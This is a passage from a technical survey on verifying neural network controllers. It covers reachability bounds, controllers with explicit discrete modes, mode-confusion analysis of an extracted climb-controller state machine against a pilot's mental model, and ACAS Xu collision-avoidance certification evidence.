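Loose bounds produce spurious behaviour. Suppose x_next = x + u, the controller uses u = −0.5x, and one cell contains x from 1 up to 2. The command u then lies between −1 and −0.5. Adding the ranges of x and u separately puts x_next between 0 and 1.5, so the machine gets a transition from the cell to itself, which allows x to stay at or above 1 forever. The true range is 0.5 up to 1, because a larger x always comes with a stronger command. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*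 (2026) describes bounding the controller and plant together, which can preserve this relationship between x and u.

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, compared three ways to bound the reachable states of a taxiing aircraft that steers by camera. They replaced the camera with a network that generates images from the aircraft's position and heading, and divided the state space into 128 × 128 cells. From one starting cell, bounding the controller and plant separately left 55 cells reachable after two steps. Bounding them together reduced this to 40, and bounding both steps as one large network reduced it to 25.

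Rounding up to whole cells at every step causes a different error. Cai and colleagues also studied a car that brakes for a stopped vehicle, using a 100 × 100 grid of distances and speeds and 20 control decisions per second. A slow car moves much less than one cell between decisions, but the bounds touch the next cell, so the abstract car can advance a whole cell at every step until it crashes. Checking one step at a time proved none of the 10,000 cells safe, even those far away at almost zero speed. Checking up to three steps together proved 2,669 safe. Simulations had found 3,463 unsafe, which left 3,868 inconclusive.

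Reducing the control rate to 5 decisions per second made the controller easier to verify, cutting the inconclusive share from 38.7% to 3.5%, but also made it slightly worse.

Smaller cells also reduce spurious behaviour, but halving their width multiplies their number by 4 for two variables and by 4,096 for twelve. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) therefore splits only undecided cells. Before splitting, it uses simulations that take little compute to distinguish undecided cells with loose bounds from those that contain both safe and unsafe starting points.

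### The largest systems so far

The braking analysis took the equivalent of 374 hours on one graphics processor. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) spent another 120 hours on the 3,868 inconclusive cells and settled 1,116 of them, some with a simple argument about braking distance that doesn't involve the network.

Their method, CLIPPER, can handle more variables when it follows a small set of starting states for a fixed number of steps instead of building a machine for the whole grid. They compared it with five other tools on 12 problems from a 2025 verification competition, converted to discrete time steps. These are some of CLIPPER's results:

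| System | State variables | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | Proved safe in 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | Proved safe in 3.5 s |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | Proved safe in 865 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | Requirement false; bounds computed in 14.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Inconclusive |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Inconclusive |

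No other tool solved the docking or quadrotor problem either. The largest systems proved to meet the requirement therefore had six variables, and the proofs covered at most 50 steps and not what happens between them. A mode-confusion analysis must cover longer runs and allow any pilot input at every step.

The controllers in these tests have no memory. For a recurrent controller, the grid must include the hidden units as well as the plant. At 100 intervals per unit, ten hidden units would multiply the number of cells by 10^20. Verification takes much less computation if the controller itself uses a finite grid and assigns one action to each cell, as in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026). The verifier then only has to compute where the plant can go, because there are no network outputs to bound.

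## Controllers built with explicit discrete modes

Proofs about a recurrent controller take a lot of computation partly because its memory is continuous. Engineers can avoid this by building a controller whose modes a program can read directly. In one design, a selector switches between separate controllers. In another, a network keeps its memory in discrete codes. In a third, engineers distil a trained network into a state machine and use that as the controller.

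### A selector that switches between networks

*BAT* (Baek, Kim and Ha, 2026) controls a humanoid robot with two neural networks and a learned selector that chooses between them five times a second. One network controls the upper and lower body separately, which makes it steady and precise. The other moves the whole body together, which suits running. Both networks stay fixed while the selector is trained.

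They joined recorded motions into chains and counted a run as successful if the robot finished the chain without falling:

| Method | Success, familiar motions | Success, new motions | Switches per run, familiar | Switches per run, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAT's selector | 85.2% | 71.3% | 1.43 | 2.16 |
| Selector trained without examples of good switches | 0% | 0% | 6.61 | 7.15 |
| Option-Critic, an earlier learned selector | 48.8% | 30.6% | 0 | 0 |
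| Separate-body network alone | 52.2% | 30.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Whole-body network alone | 29.2% | 23.8% | 0 | 0 |

Explicit modes improved performance here, since neither network alone did nearly as well. Baek and colleagues also tested a gated controller that blends the two networks' outputs, and it succeeded on 66.8% of the familiar chains. A blend is harder to describe as a list of modes because its weights can vary continuously.

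Even with BAT's selector, the mode includes more than which network is active. The selector contains two predictors: one uses only the planned motion, and the other also uses the robot's state. When they disagree, a router chooses between them using a score for how unfamiliar the recent motion is. It changes to the motion-only predictor when the score rises above 2.69, and changes back when it falls to 1.75. Between these thresholds, such as at 2.2, the router keeps its previous setting, so two robots with the same active network, posture and score could use different networks next. A display that showed only the active network would hide this part of the mode.

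Each switch also takes time, because BAT starts from the robot's current joint positions and moves gradually towards the new network's targets. An operator's model with two modes would leave out this transition, just as the pilot's model of the MD-88 left out levelling-off mode.

### Memory made of discrete codes

Discrete codes can also go inside a single network. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) replaced a transformer's activation vectors with sums of the k most similar vectors from a learned list, the codebook. They tested this on sequences from a random state machine with 100 states. Without codebooks, 96.8% of the transitions that the transformer generated were valid. With codebooks throughout the network and one active code in each, the share fell to 63.7%. With 16 active codes it was 91.5%, but 16 codes from a list of 20,000 allow about 3 × 10^55 combinations,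 too many to list.

In the one-code version, the codes for particular states identified those states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. Replacing one state's codes with another's shifted the predictions almost entirely to the second state. In a language model with 410 million parameters, codebooks with eight active codes lowered next-token accuracy from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the accuracy of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. A transformer can also look up earlier tokens, so its current codes aren't its whole memory.

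A similar problem can arise in a recurrent controller. In *Remember what you did?* (2026), a robot policy chooses actions using the current observation and a memory code, which it computes from a continuous hidden state. Two runs with the same code could have different hidden states, and so later behave differently on identical inputs.

*Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* measures how much information a discrete code can leave out. In one task, a robot sees which side to grasp an object from and which of two slots to put it in, then waits. It needs 2 bits of memory while waiting, 1 bit after the grasp and none after placing the object. A code that summarized a continuous recurrent state contained only 1.06 bits during the wait, so the network kept the rest elsewhere. When the code was the only memory, successful networks stored 2.00 bits in it.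 Even then, a robot can store information in its pose, for example by leaning towards the side it will grasp from, so a complete model has to include the robot's body.

Networks with discrete memory are harder to train. On a task that needs eight memory states, none of 24 training runs succeeded with 8 codes, 5 succeeded with 12 codes, and 23 succeeded with 24 codes. On a maze task with long delays, an ordinary recurrent network with 128 units was more reliable than one with discrete memory.

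### LEXPOP

Hudák and colleagues had the same difficulty when they trained a discrete network directly by reinforcement learning. It explored poorly and improved much more slowly than an ordinary recurrent network. Their method, LEXPOP, therefore trains the ordinary network first and makes it discrete afterwards. It needs a complete model of the environment, with finite lists of states, actions and observations and a known probability for every transition. The controller sees only the observations. LEXPOP has four steps:

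1. Train a recurrent policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator of the model.
2. Run the policy in 256 parallel simulations and record about a million observations and actions.
3. Extract a finite-state controller, whose states are called memory nodes. For every node and observation, it gives the probability of each action and each next node.
4. Combine the controller with the environment model and compute its expected score with Storm, a probabilistic model checker.

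There are two ways to do the third step. One uses the state-merging algorithm Alergia, so the number of nodes depends on the data. The other trains a second network to copy the recorded actions while its memory passes through a fixed number of nodes. This network gives the nodes a list of scores p, adds random noise g from a Gumbel distribution, and computes

y = softmax((p + g)/τ)

where softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If the noisy scores for two nodes are 2 and 0, y is about (0.88, 0.12) when τ = 1 and (0.9997, 0.0003) when τ = 0.25. Training lowers τ gradually, so the network moves from a mixture of nodes towards a single choice. The formula has a usable slope throughout, unlike the rounding step in a quantized bottleneck. Afterwards, the program feeds every combination of node and observation through the copying network and writes down the result, which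 leaves no empty cells.

For the fourth step, let z be the observation in environment state s. If the controller is in node n, the probability of moving to state s′ and node n′ is

P(s′, n′ | s, n) = η(n′ | n, z) × Σ_a δ(a | n, z) T(s′ | s, a)

where δ gives the controller's action probabilities, η gives its next-node probabilities, and T gives the environment's transitions. The result is a Markov chain with one state for each pair (s, n), and Storm can compute its expected score without sampling any runs.

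These are some of the results, averaged over the middle half of ten training runs. Higher scores are better:

| Benchmark | Environment states | Observations | Recurrent policy, simulated | Alergia (nodes) | Gumbel-softmax, 3 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 22 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | 2,700 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | 3,700 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 |
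| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 158,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 889 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 |

On network-5-10-8, reducing the memory to three nodes worsened the score by only about 1%. SAYNT, an existing planner that works directly from the model, scored −16.12 on that benchmark, although it did much better than LEXPOP on rocks-16, scoring −36.91.

A controller with only three nodes can still be hard to read, because its action also depends on the observation. Its table has about 11,100 combinations of node and observation for network-5-10-8 and about 474,000 for evade-n17. The Pong machines also used few states but relied heavily on the observations.

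The loss can also be larger. A second version of LEXPOP handles a set of possible environments. After each extraction, it finds the environment where the controller does worst and adds it to the training. On the avoid-large benchmark, which has 7,056 environments, the gap between the recurrent policy and the extracted controller grew as the policy improved. When Hudák and colleagues let the copying network keep a continuous memory, it performed about as well as the policy, so the ten-node limit had caused the gap. A small machine may fall further behind a policy that improves by using more memory.

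### Deploying the machine or using it as evidence

Storm's score for a three-node controller is exact, but it applies only to that controller in the given environment model. It does not guarantee anything about the recurrent policy, whose score of −12.56 was estimated from simulations.

Mistakes in copying the policy don't matter if engineers deploy the extracted controller, as in Carr and colleagues' method, because Storm evaluates the controller with those mistakes included. If engineers deploy the original policy and use the controller to argue that the policy is safe, each mistake could make the argument wrong. For example, the four-state recognizer is bad evidence about Watrous and Kuhn's network that accepted 000, but a system that ran the recognizer would reject every string containing 000.

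The environment model still has to be justified before deployment. If it makes strong gusts too rare, the risk Storm computes will be wrong, even though the calculation is exact. LEXPOP's second version protects against this only if the real environment is in its set of environment models. An aircraft's continuous sensor readings would also need a mapper, and the guarantee doesn't cover the mapper's errors.

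### State machines written as programs

The machine can also be a short program from the start. Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, learned machines in which each mode has a simple action rule and explicit conditions for leaving it. This one drives a car out of a tight parking space:

| Mode | Speed | Steering | Condition for leaving |
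|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and left | 2.4 | 0.35 | Car in front within 0.31: reverse. Sideways position −1.13 or less: straighten |
| Reverse | −2.0 | −0.09 | Car behind within 0.33: forward and left |
| Straighten | 1.6 | −0.35 | Heading 1.58 or less: stop |

The car alternates between the first two modes as often as needed, so the same state machine can handle spaces smaller than those in training. People can also edit the state machine. Inala and colleagues increased the steering in the first mode and let the car get closer to the neighbouring cars, and it still drove out of the space.

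One method learns a state machine by alternating between two steps. An optimizer finds a good sequence of actions for each starting position, then a second program fits modes and switching conditions to those sequences. In the next round, the optimizer favours sequences that the current machine can nearly reproduce. The method solved six control tasks, using at most four modes for each. The number of possible transition structures grows exponentially with the number of modes, so larger machines would be much harder to learn.

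Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, where they trained 30 parking machines and 15 neural networks. The machines got out from an average of 26% of the training positions and 16% of the harder test positions, compared with 86% and 18% for the networks. But two of the machines succeeded from all 100 positions in both sets, while no network solved every test position. Inala and colleagues, who reported the best of five runs, may have been lucky or used a more favourable set-up, because at a rate of two in 30, five runs would include a perfect machine only about 29% of the time.

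In a car-racing simulator, programs that switched between simple feedback controllers were 13% slower than neural networks on one training track and 45% slower on another, but they completed new tracks on which the networks crashed. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs succeeded there because they drove more slowly, so they trained networks with a reward that encouraged caution. Only 17 of 45 networks learned to complete their training track, but most of those could also drive the new tracks. The programs' success on new tracks is therefore weak evidence that explicit modes help.

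*Program Machine Policy* (2023) uses a readable program for each mode and chooses the next mode with a learned function. An engineer can read what each mode does, but not necessarily when it will end.

### Machines taken from the task

In automaton-guided learning, the automaton comes from the task requirement. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must keep visiting two offices forever. This requirement translates into a three-state automaton that tracks the robot's progress through each round. If the policy receives the automaton's state along with its observations, it can turn left at a corridor junction on the way to one office and right on the way to the other.

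A separate network can handle each destination. *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (2022) combines networks that each steer towards one region and avoid others, and verifies that the combination meets the full requirement. *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks* (2023) searches for an order in which to run trained controllers so that the task succeeds with probability one from every starting state in a given set. The automaton in such a system shows which part of the task is under way, but doesn't describe how the network behaves during that part.

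### How named modes can mislead

A single named mode can contain several learned regimes. An autopilot might use one network for "climb" that responds normally in a gentle climb but ignores small changes of selected altitude in a steep one. Engineers can look for these regimes by listing the linear regions of each mode's network, or by building a closed-loop abstraction for each mode. This is easier than analyzing one large network if each mode operates in a limited range of conditions, but that range must include every state the aircraft can be in just after switching into the mode.

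Checking the modes separately isn't enough, because rapid switching between two stable controllers can make a system unstable. A minimum dwell time, which keeps each controller active for a while before the next switch, can prevent this. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) requires a dwell time of τ steps, where

τ > log κ / log(1/ρ)

Here κ limits how much a deviation can grow at first under any of the controllers, and ρ is the factor by which the bound then shrinks at each step. With κ = 4 and ρ = 0.9, the dwell time must be at least 14 steps. If the system switched every five steps, the bound would grow by a factor of 4 × 0.9^5, or about 2.4, at each switch. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) calculates a separate dwell time for each pair of current and next modes.

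Hysteresis also limits how often a system switches modes. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026), a system enters one mode when a decision score reaches h and the other when the score falls to −h. Between these values, the system stays in its current mode. If h is 1 and the score changes by at most 0.5 per second, switches are at least four seconds apart.

Training can also make switching less sensitive to small disturbances. *Differentiable Hybrid-Action Neural Feedback Control for District Heating Networks* (2026) compares two ways of training a controller with on/off gates. In one comparison, deterministic training left almost all the gate scores within 3 of the switching point, while training with Gumbel noise put almost all of them more than 10 away.

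Dwell times can confuse an operator. During the 14 steps, the selector might ignore a pilot's request that it would accept one step later, even though the mode display looks the same at both steps. A mode-confusion analysis would have to include the timer, which turns two modes into as many as 28 states. A delay could also be dangerous in an emergency. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) applies the dwell time only to the return from a high-assurance controller to a high-performance one, so the switch to the safer controller isn't delayed.

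Finally, a network may use a mode for something other than its name suggests. Both district heating controllers had a gate for water flow through an electric boiler. They never closed it, and used the open valve as a bypass. An operator who took "boiler flow on" to mean that the boiler was heating the water could be wrong.

Engineers can test whether a mode's name is accurate by forcing the controller into that mode from many starting points and observing its behavior. In "altitude hold", for example, the aircraft should stay close to its altitude, and a change in the selected altitude should have the effect described in the manual. Engineers should also count how often each transition occurs. Option-Critic could switch between the robot's two networks but never did so in Baek and colleagues' tests, so a diagram of its design would include transitions it may never use.

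## Running a mode-confusion analysis on an extracted machine

When a network has no explicit modes, an analyst can first extract a state machine from it. The analyst can then compare that machine with a pilot's mental model, a comparison Rushby made for the MD-88. The climb controller below is invented, but analyzing a real one would take the same steps.

### A climb controller with four states

Suppose a recurrent network controls an aircraft during climbs, and extraction gives a machine with four states. An analyst has named each state based on what the aircraft does in it. In the state named "protection", the network lowers the nose to regain speed. Nobody programmed this behavior, and the cockpit display shows "climb" while it lasts.

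| State | Display | New climb rate | Events that change the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold (start) | "hold" | Ignored | Pilot selects a higher altitude: climb |
| Climb | "climb" | Obeyed | Aircraft comes near the altitude: level-off. Speed drops too low: protection |
| Level-off | "level-off" | Ignored | Aircraft reaches the altitude: hold. Pilot selects a higher altitude: climb |
| Protection | "climb" | Ignored | Speed recovers: climb. Aircraft comes near the altitude: level-off |

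Every other event leaves the state unchanged. The pilot's mental model is the same table without the protection row. In that model a drop in speed doesn't change the state, so the pilot expects the aircraft to follow a new rate whenever it is climbing.

To compare the two, a program feeds the same events to both machines and keeps track of the pair of states they are in. There are 12 possible pairs, but only four can occur:

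| Controller, pilot's model | Controller's response to a new rate | What the pilot expects | Possible next pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold, hold | Ignores it | Ignored | Climb, climb |
| Climb, climb | Obeys it | Obeyed | Level-off, level-off; protection, climb |
| Level-off, level-off | Ignores it | Ignored | Hold, hold; climb, climb |
| Protection, climb | Ignores it | Obeyed | Climb, climb; level-off, level-off |

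The last pair is the mismatch. A search that tries shorter sequences first finds the quickest way to a surprise:

1. The pilot selects a higher altitude.
2. The speed drops too low.
3. The pilot sets a new climb rate, and nothing happens.

The two machines diverge at step 2, but the pilot can't notice until step 3. A pilot who never changes the rate won't notice the mismatch at all. Bredereke and Lankenau give a similar pair of machines that diverge after the second input but produce different outputs only after the fourth.

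### The hidden-mode test

Joshi and colleagues' test for hidden modes finds the same problem without using a mental model. Climb and protection are the only two states with the same display, and they respond differently to a new rate, so protection is a hidden mode.

The pilot can see the airspeed but cannot always work out the network's state from it. Suppose the network enters protection below 140 knots and leaves it above 150. At 145 knots, the mode display and the airspeed are the same in both states. Even a pilot who knew both limits would have to remember which one the speed had crossed last.

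### Replaying the trace

So far the surprise has appeared only in the extracted machine. To check whether the actual network also produces it, the analyst has to turn the three events into a simulated flight in which the network controls the aircraft. The flight might start level at 5,000 feet with the network's memory reset. The tester selects 10,000 feet, reduces thrust until the speed falls to 135 knots, then raises the requested climb rate from 1,000 to 1,500 feet per minute.

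The climb rate may be changing anyway, so the tester should repeat the flight without the last command. If the aircraft moves identically in both flights, the network ignored the command.

In that case the finding stands even if the machine disagrees with the network on half of all other inputs, because the evidence is now the network's own behaviour. The finding still depends on the simulator being accurate enough and on the mental model matching what real pilots expect.

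A tester can also use the machine to find out how general the problem is. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) applied black-box checking to recurrent networks. When a violation passed through a loop in the learned machine, the method repeated the loop to generate a family of violations. The climb controller has a loop from climb to protection and back, so a tester could send it through this loop once, twice or ten times before setting the new rate. If the network ignores the command every time, the fault is systematic. If it does so only on the first pass, the cause may be how the flight started.

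Khmelnitsky et al. found wrongly classified inputs faster this way than by random sampling or by extracting a complete machine before checking it. Pellen and colleagues add a monitor that checks the system's output on every query the learner makes. If the pilot's mental model were the specification, such a monitor could detect a surprise before the machine was fully extracted.

### When the replay fails

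Suppose instead that the network follows the new rate at 135 knots. This doesn't yet show that the trace is spurious, because "speed drops too low" covers a range of speeds, and the network might still fail to respond to the command at 125. The tester should try several speeds, as well as several ways of losing speed.

If some of these flights reproduce the surprise and others don't, the abstraction is too coarse, and the failed replays show where to refine it:

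- **The input symbol may be too broad.** If the network ignores the command only below 130 knots, the analyst splits the symbol at 130. "Slow" then leaves the controller in climb and "very slow" takes it to protection.
- **The state may be too broad.** The network might ignore the command after a gradual loss of speed but obey it after a sudden gust, even at the same airspeed. The cluster called "protection" then contains two kinds of hidden vector. The analyst compares the vectors from the two sets of flights and splits the cluster between them.

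If no flight reproduces the surprise, the trace is probably spurious, meaning that the machine responds incorrectly to a new rate in protection. If L* is used, it then corrects the machine using the trace, as in black-box checking, and the search runs again.

### Deleting one transition

Now suppose the surprise is real, but the controller enters protection in only 4 of every 10,000 flights. The chance that a sample of 1,000 flights contains no such entry is

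(1 − 0.0004)^1000 ≈ 0.67

Two times out of three, an analyst who extracts the machine from 1,000 recorded flights gets three states: hold, climb and level-off. This machine is identical to the pilot's mental model, so the model checker reports no error. The hidden-mode test also passes, because no two states share a display.

A fleet that makes 1,000 climbs a day would enter protection about once every two and a half days. It would take around 7,500 recorded flights to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one entry. Even then, unless the pilot happened to change the rate during that episode, the recordings would not show that protection ignores a new rate. It is much quicker to try the input deliberately, as with the MD-88's levelling-off mode.

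Whether the gap is visible depends on what the recordings contain. If the speed never dropped too low, the table has an empty cell, and a checker that treats it as unknown will return the two events that lead to it. If it did, but never far enough to trigger protection, the cell contains "climb" and looks complete.

The analysis can also become circular. The manual for a conventional autopilot comes from its specification. For a learned controller, somebody might write the manual from the extracted machine and then use it as the mental model. The mental model and the machine would then agree by construction, including on everything the extraction missed. The mental model needs a separate source, such as what pilots already expect from other autopilots.

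The possible results are therefore worth very different amounts:

| Result | What it is worth |
|---|---|
| The checker finds a surprise and the network reproduces it | The network really does this in the simulator, whatever the machine's fidelity |
| The checker finds a surprise and no replay reproduces it | It shows where the machine is probably wrong, and nothing about whether the controller is safe |
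| The checker finds nothing, and the machine comes from recordings or queries | The mental model fits the behaviour seen so far; other surprises may exist |
| The checker finds nothing, and the machine is a proven over-approximation of the closed loop | A pilot with this mental model won't meet this kind of surprise, provided the models of the aircraft and display are right |

The last result is the one a safety case would want, and for a recurrent controller it is currently very hard to get.

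### Learning a mental model that is safe to hold

The closest published work computes the smallest mental model that avoids surprises, rather than proposing a mental model and looking for surprises. *Learning system abstractions for human operators* (Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2011) addresses the problem of generating such models. *A Formal Framework for the Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (Combéfis, 2013) gives the theory and three algorithms, one of them based on L*.

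The theory separates commands, which the operator gives, from observations, which the system produces. A mental model allows "full control" if two conditions hold in every pair of states that the system and the model can reach together:

commands(system) = commands(model)

observations(system) ⊆ observations(model)

The operator must know exactly which commands will work, but may be prepared for observations that never occur. If we count an ignored command as unavailable, the pilot's model of the climb controller violates the condition on commands when the controller is in protection.

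The theory also shows whether better training could solve the problem. A full-control model exists only if the operator's past actions and observations determine which commands are available. Suppose the pilot doesn't notice the drop into protection. After the pilot selects a higher altitude, the controller could be in climb, where a new rate works, or in protection, where it doesn't. No mental model, however detailed, would let the pilot tell which mode the controller is in, so a better manual won't help.

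If the display announces protection, a full-control model exists, and the smallest one has three states. It must keep protection separate, but it combines hold and level-off because in both the controller ignores a new rate and starts climbing when the pilot selects a higher altitude.

The L* version learns this model by asking about sequences of commands and observations, and each question has three possible answers. With the improved display, these would be some of the answers for the climb controller:

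- "Select a higher altitude, set a new rate" must be in the model, because both commands work.
- "Select a higher altitude, see 'protection', set a new rate" must not be, because the controller ignores the last command.
- "See 'protection'" while still in hold is a "don't care", because it can't happen.

The learner then searches for the smallest machine that fits all the answers. For a video recorder with 3,352 states, it found a two-state model in about a second, while a direct construction took 23 seconds. The learner reached its limit of 15 minutes or four gigabytes of memory on an air conditioner with 13,608 states. Another algorithm, which merges states of the system directly, handled an air conditioner with 194,400 states in 49 seconds, but it doesn't always find the smallest model.

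Combéfis also adapted the method to look for mode confusion in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine involved in fatal overdoses in the 1980s. The machine took eight seconds to switch between its X-ray and electron beams. When he treated the end of this delay as invisible to the operator, the algorithm found no safe mental model and returned a sequence in which the operator selects X-rays, changes to electrons and then changes back. This confusion led to several of the accidents.

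His largest test was a model of a Boeing 777 autopilot, which was too big to analyse whole. He cut it down, for example by allowing only five target speeds, from 248 to 252 knots. For one fragment with 7,680 states, the smallest full-control model had 25. An analysis of the airspeed modes showed that the autopilot could switch by itself from "hold current airspeed" to "maintain airspeed target", so a pilot who had just pressed the airspeed knob couldn't be sure which mode was active.

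In all these cases the algorithm learned from a hand-written model of the system, which it could search to check each hypothesis. With a neural network, tests would have to replace this search, and "don't care" would often mean only that nobody had seen the sequence.

### Work that a conventional autopilot does not need

An analyst has to decide what to call each state extracted from a learned controller, and the name affects the result. If the analyst had called protection "slow climb", a reviewer might reasonably have expected it to obey a new rate. Combéfis suggests grouping the states that a full-control model can merge, as one way to find candidate modes without naming them first. An operator doesn't need to distinguish the states within a group, but someone still has to describe each group in the manual.

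Changing the display is also harder, because the network has no mode variable for the display to read. To show "protection", a separate program would have to read the network's hidden state during the flight and determine which abstract state it belongs to. The abstraction would then be part of the aircraft, and any error in it could mislead the pilot.

Showing more information doesn't always make the operator's task simpler, either. These are the smallest full-control models that Combéfis found for the same autopilot fragment with different variables on display:

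| Variables the pilot can see | States | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 180 |
| Airspeed target | 21 | 180 |
| Lateral target | 46 | 360 |
| Selected lateral target | 146 | 1,080 |
| All, apart from the outputs of the logic tables | 1 | 10,270 |

With all these variables visible, the pilot has nothing to remember, but has to know 10,270 rules for reading the display.

The machine's input alphabet must include the pilot's commands as separate inputs, which extraction methods for learned policies usually don't provide. For example, Hudák and colleagues extract their controllers from sequences of observations and actions, where a pilot's command would be just another part of the observation. An analyst can't check full control on such a machine until someone marks which changes come from the pilot and which from the aircraft. Training may also have included few rate commands at low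 speed, so the network's response to them could be close to accidental.

Retraining changes the weights, and with them the hidden vectors, the clusters and possibly the modes, so a cluster's old name may mean nothing in the new network. The analyst has to repeat the extraction, but can keep the pilot's mental model and replay the old traces as regression tests. Rushby proposed a similar check for pilots who move between aircraft, in which a mental model of the Airbus A320 would be run against the actual A340 to show where they need conversion training. A retrained network is in effect a slightly different aircraft with the same cockpit. Pilots would also need time to learn any new behaviour. *Learning Safe Interactions and Full-Control* (Maudoux, Pecheur and Combéfis, 2017) addresses this learning problem for complex automated systems in general.

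### How close published work has come

No published study appears to have extracted a machine from a learned controller, compared it with an operator's mental model, and replayed the resulting surprises on the network. Nor does any study appear to have checked an extracted policy machine against people's expectations in a simpler way.

Carr et al. and Hudák et al. model-check their extracted controllers against task requirements or expected scores, not against an operator's mental model. In Carr et al.'s method, a mismatch with a mental model could in principle prompt the same repairs as a violated requirement.

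In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, the learned machine describes a simulated driver instead of a controller. The method treats driving as a game between this driver and the automation, and a solver looks for a strategy that keeps the car safe whatever the learned driver does. If there isn't one, the designers can refine the driver model or give the automation more control. They would test any strategy the solver finds on the full driver simulation and feed failures back into the learning, much like the replay step above. The case study didn't yet include this loop.

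## Abstracted and surrogate models as certification evidence in aviation

An aircraft maker that wants to install a learned controller has to convince a regulator that the controller is safe. The evidence might include a simplified model of the controller's network, which engineers call a surrogate. They also use that word for a network that replaces something larger, and the two kinds of surrogate need different evidence.

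When a network replaces a large table or a slow calculation, the network runs on the aircraft, and its maker has to show that it works at least as well as what it replaced. The network also runs on the aircraft when a state machine stands in for it during analysis, but the maker then has to show that conclusions about the state machine hold for the network too.

### A table too large for the aircraft

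ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, is the best-known case of a neural network replacing a lookup table. Its designers modelled encounters between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to new states with known probabilities. They used this model to compute scores for every state, and the system uses those scores to choose one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn left or right.

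The raw score table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). Keeping about one entry in 180 still leaves more than 2 gigabytes, while the latest versions of one flight management computer have 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores, which shrank the table by a factor of 1,000, according to *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022).

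The early prototype of ACAS Xu has 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 units. The previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs, so ACAS Xu is a controller with explicit modes.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks performed as well as the table in simulation. Christensen and colleagues report that Reluplex, an early verifier for neural networks, proved ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. A typical property is that the system commands a turn when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Proofs of such properties don't show that the networks agree with the table everywhere.

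### Storing the network's mistakes

Christensen and colleagues get full agreement with the table by storing the network's errors. They run the network on every point of the table's grid and record each input that produces a wrong advisory, along with the correct advisory. In flight, the system checks this list first and uses the network only if the input isn't there. The combination, called a Safety Net, matches the table at every grid point however inaccurate the network is, because more errors only make the list longer.

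The tests used simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. The best networks had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units and matched at least 97% of the table. Together, the network and its list of exceptions were almost 1,000 times smaller than the table for the horizontal system and more than 10 times smaller for the vertical one. The tables for the full systems are up to 10,000 times larger than these, so the method may not shrink them enough to fit into current hardware.

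The guarantee also covers only the grid points. Sensor readings usually fall between them, so the system would have to round each reading to a grid point for the guarantee to apply. An earlier Safety Net avoided this problem by using formal verifiers to compare the network with the table over whole boxes of inputs. That version covered only aircraft with no vertical separation and a single pair of speeds, and the networks agreed with the table on about 95% of the boxes.

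In the certification argument, the table is the specification, so matching it everywhere counts as testing every requirement. This can't work for most of the recurrent policies in earlier sections, which learned by trial and error and have no table to match. If the table contains a dangerous advisory, the Safety Net will also reproduce it.

### Near collisions that simulation missed

Bak and Tran tried to prove that the closed loop of aircraft and networks is safe. They made favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their method works backwards from near collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation:

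1. Divide all the near-collision states into small sets. The first attempt had 1,267,200 of them.
2. For each set, work out where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the system had issued a particular advisory.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the networks on the grid points, and keep the points where they really do issue that advisory.
4. Repeat until no earlier states are left, which proves the near collision impossible, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. That is outside the system's range, so it is a valid start for an encounter.

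The search usually found a near collision in under a minute, and replaying it without the rounding also produced a near collision. In one case, a faster intruder was approaching from behind, and the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect this jump in the input was the cause.

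They did find a proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but there was another near collision at 964 feet per second. The proof leaves out nearly all ordinary flying, since 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise.

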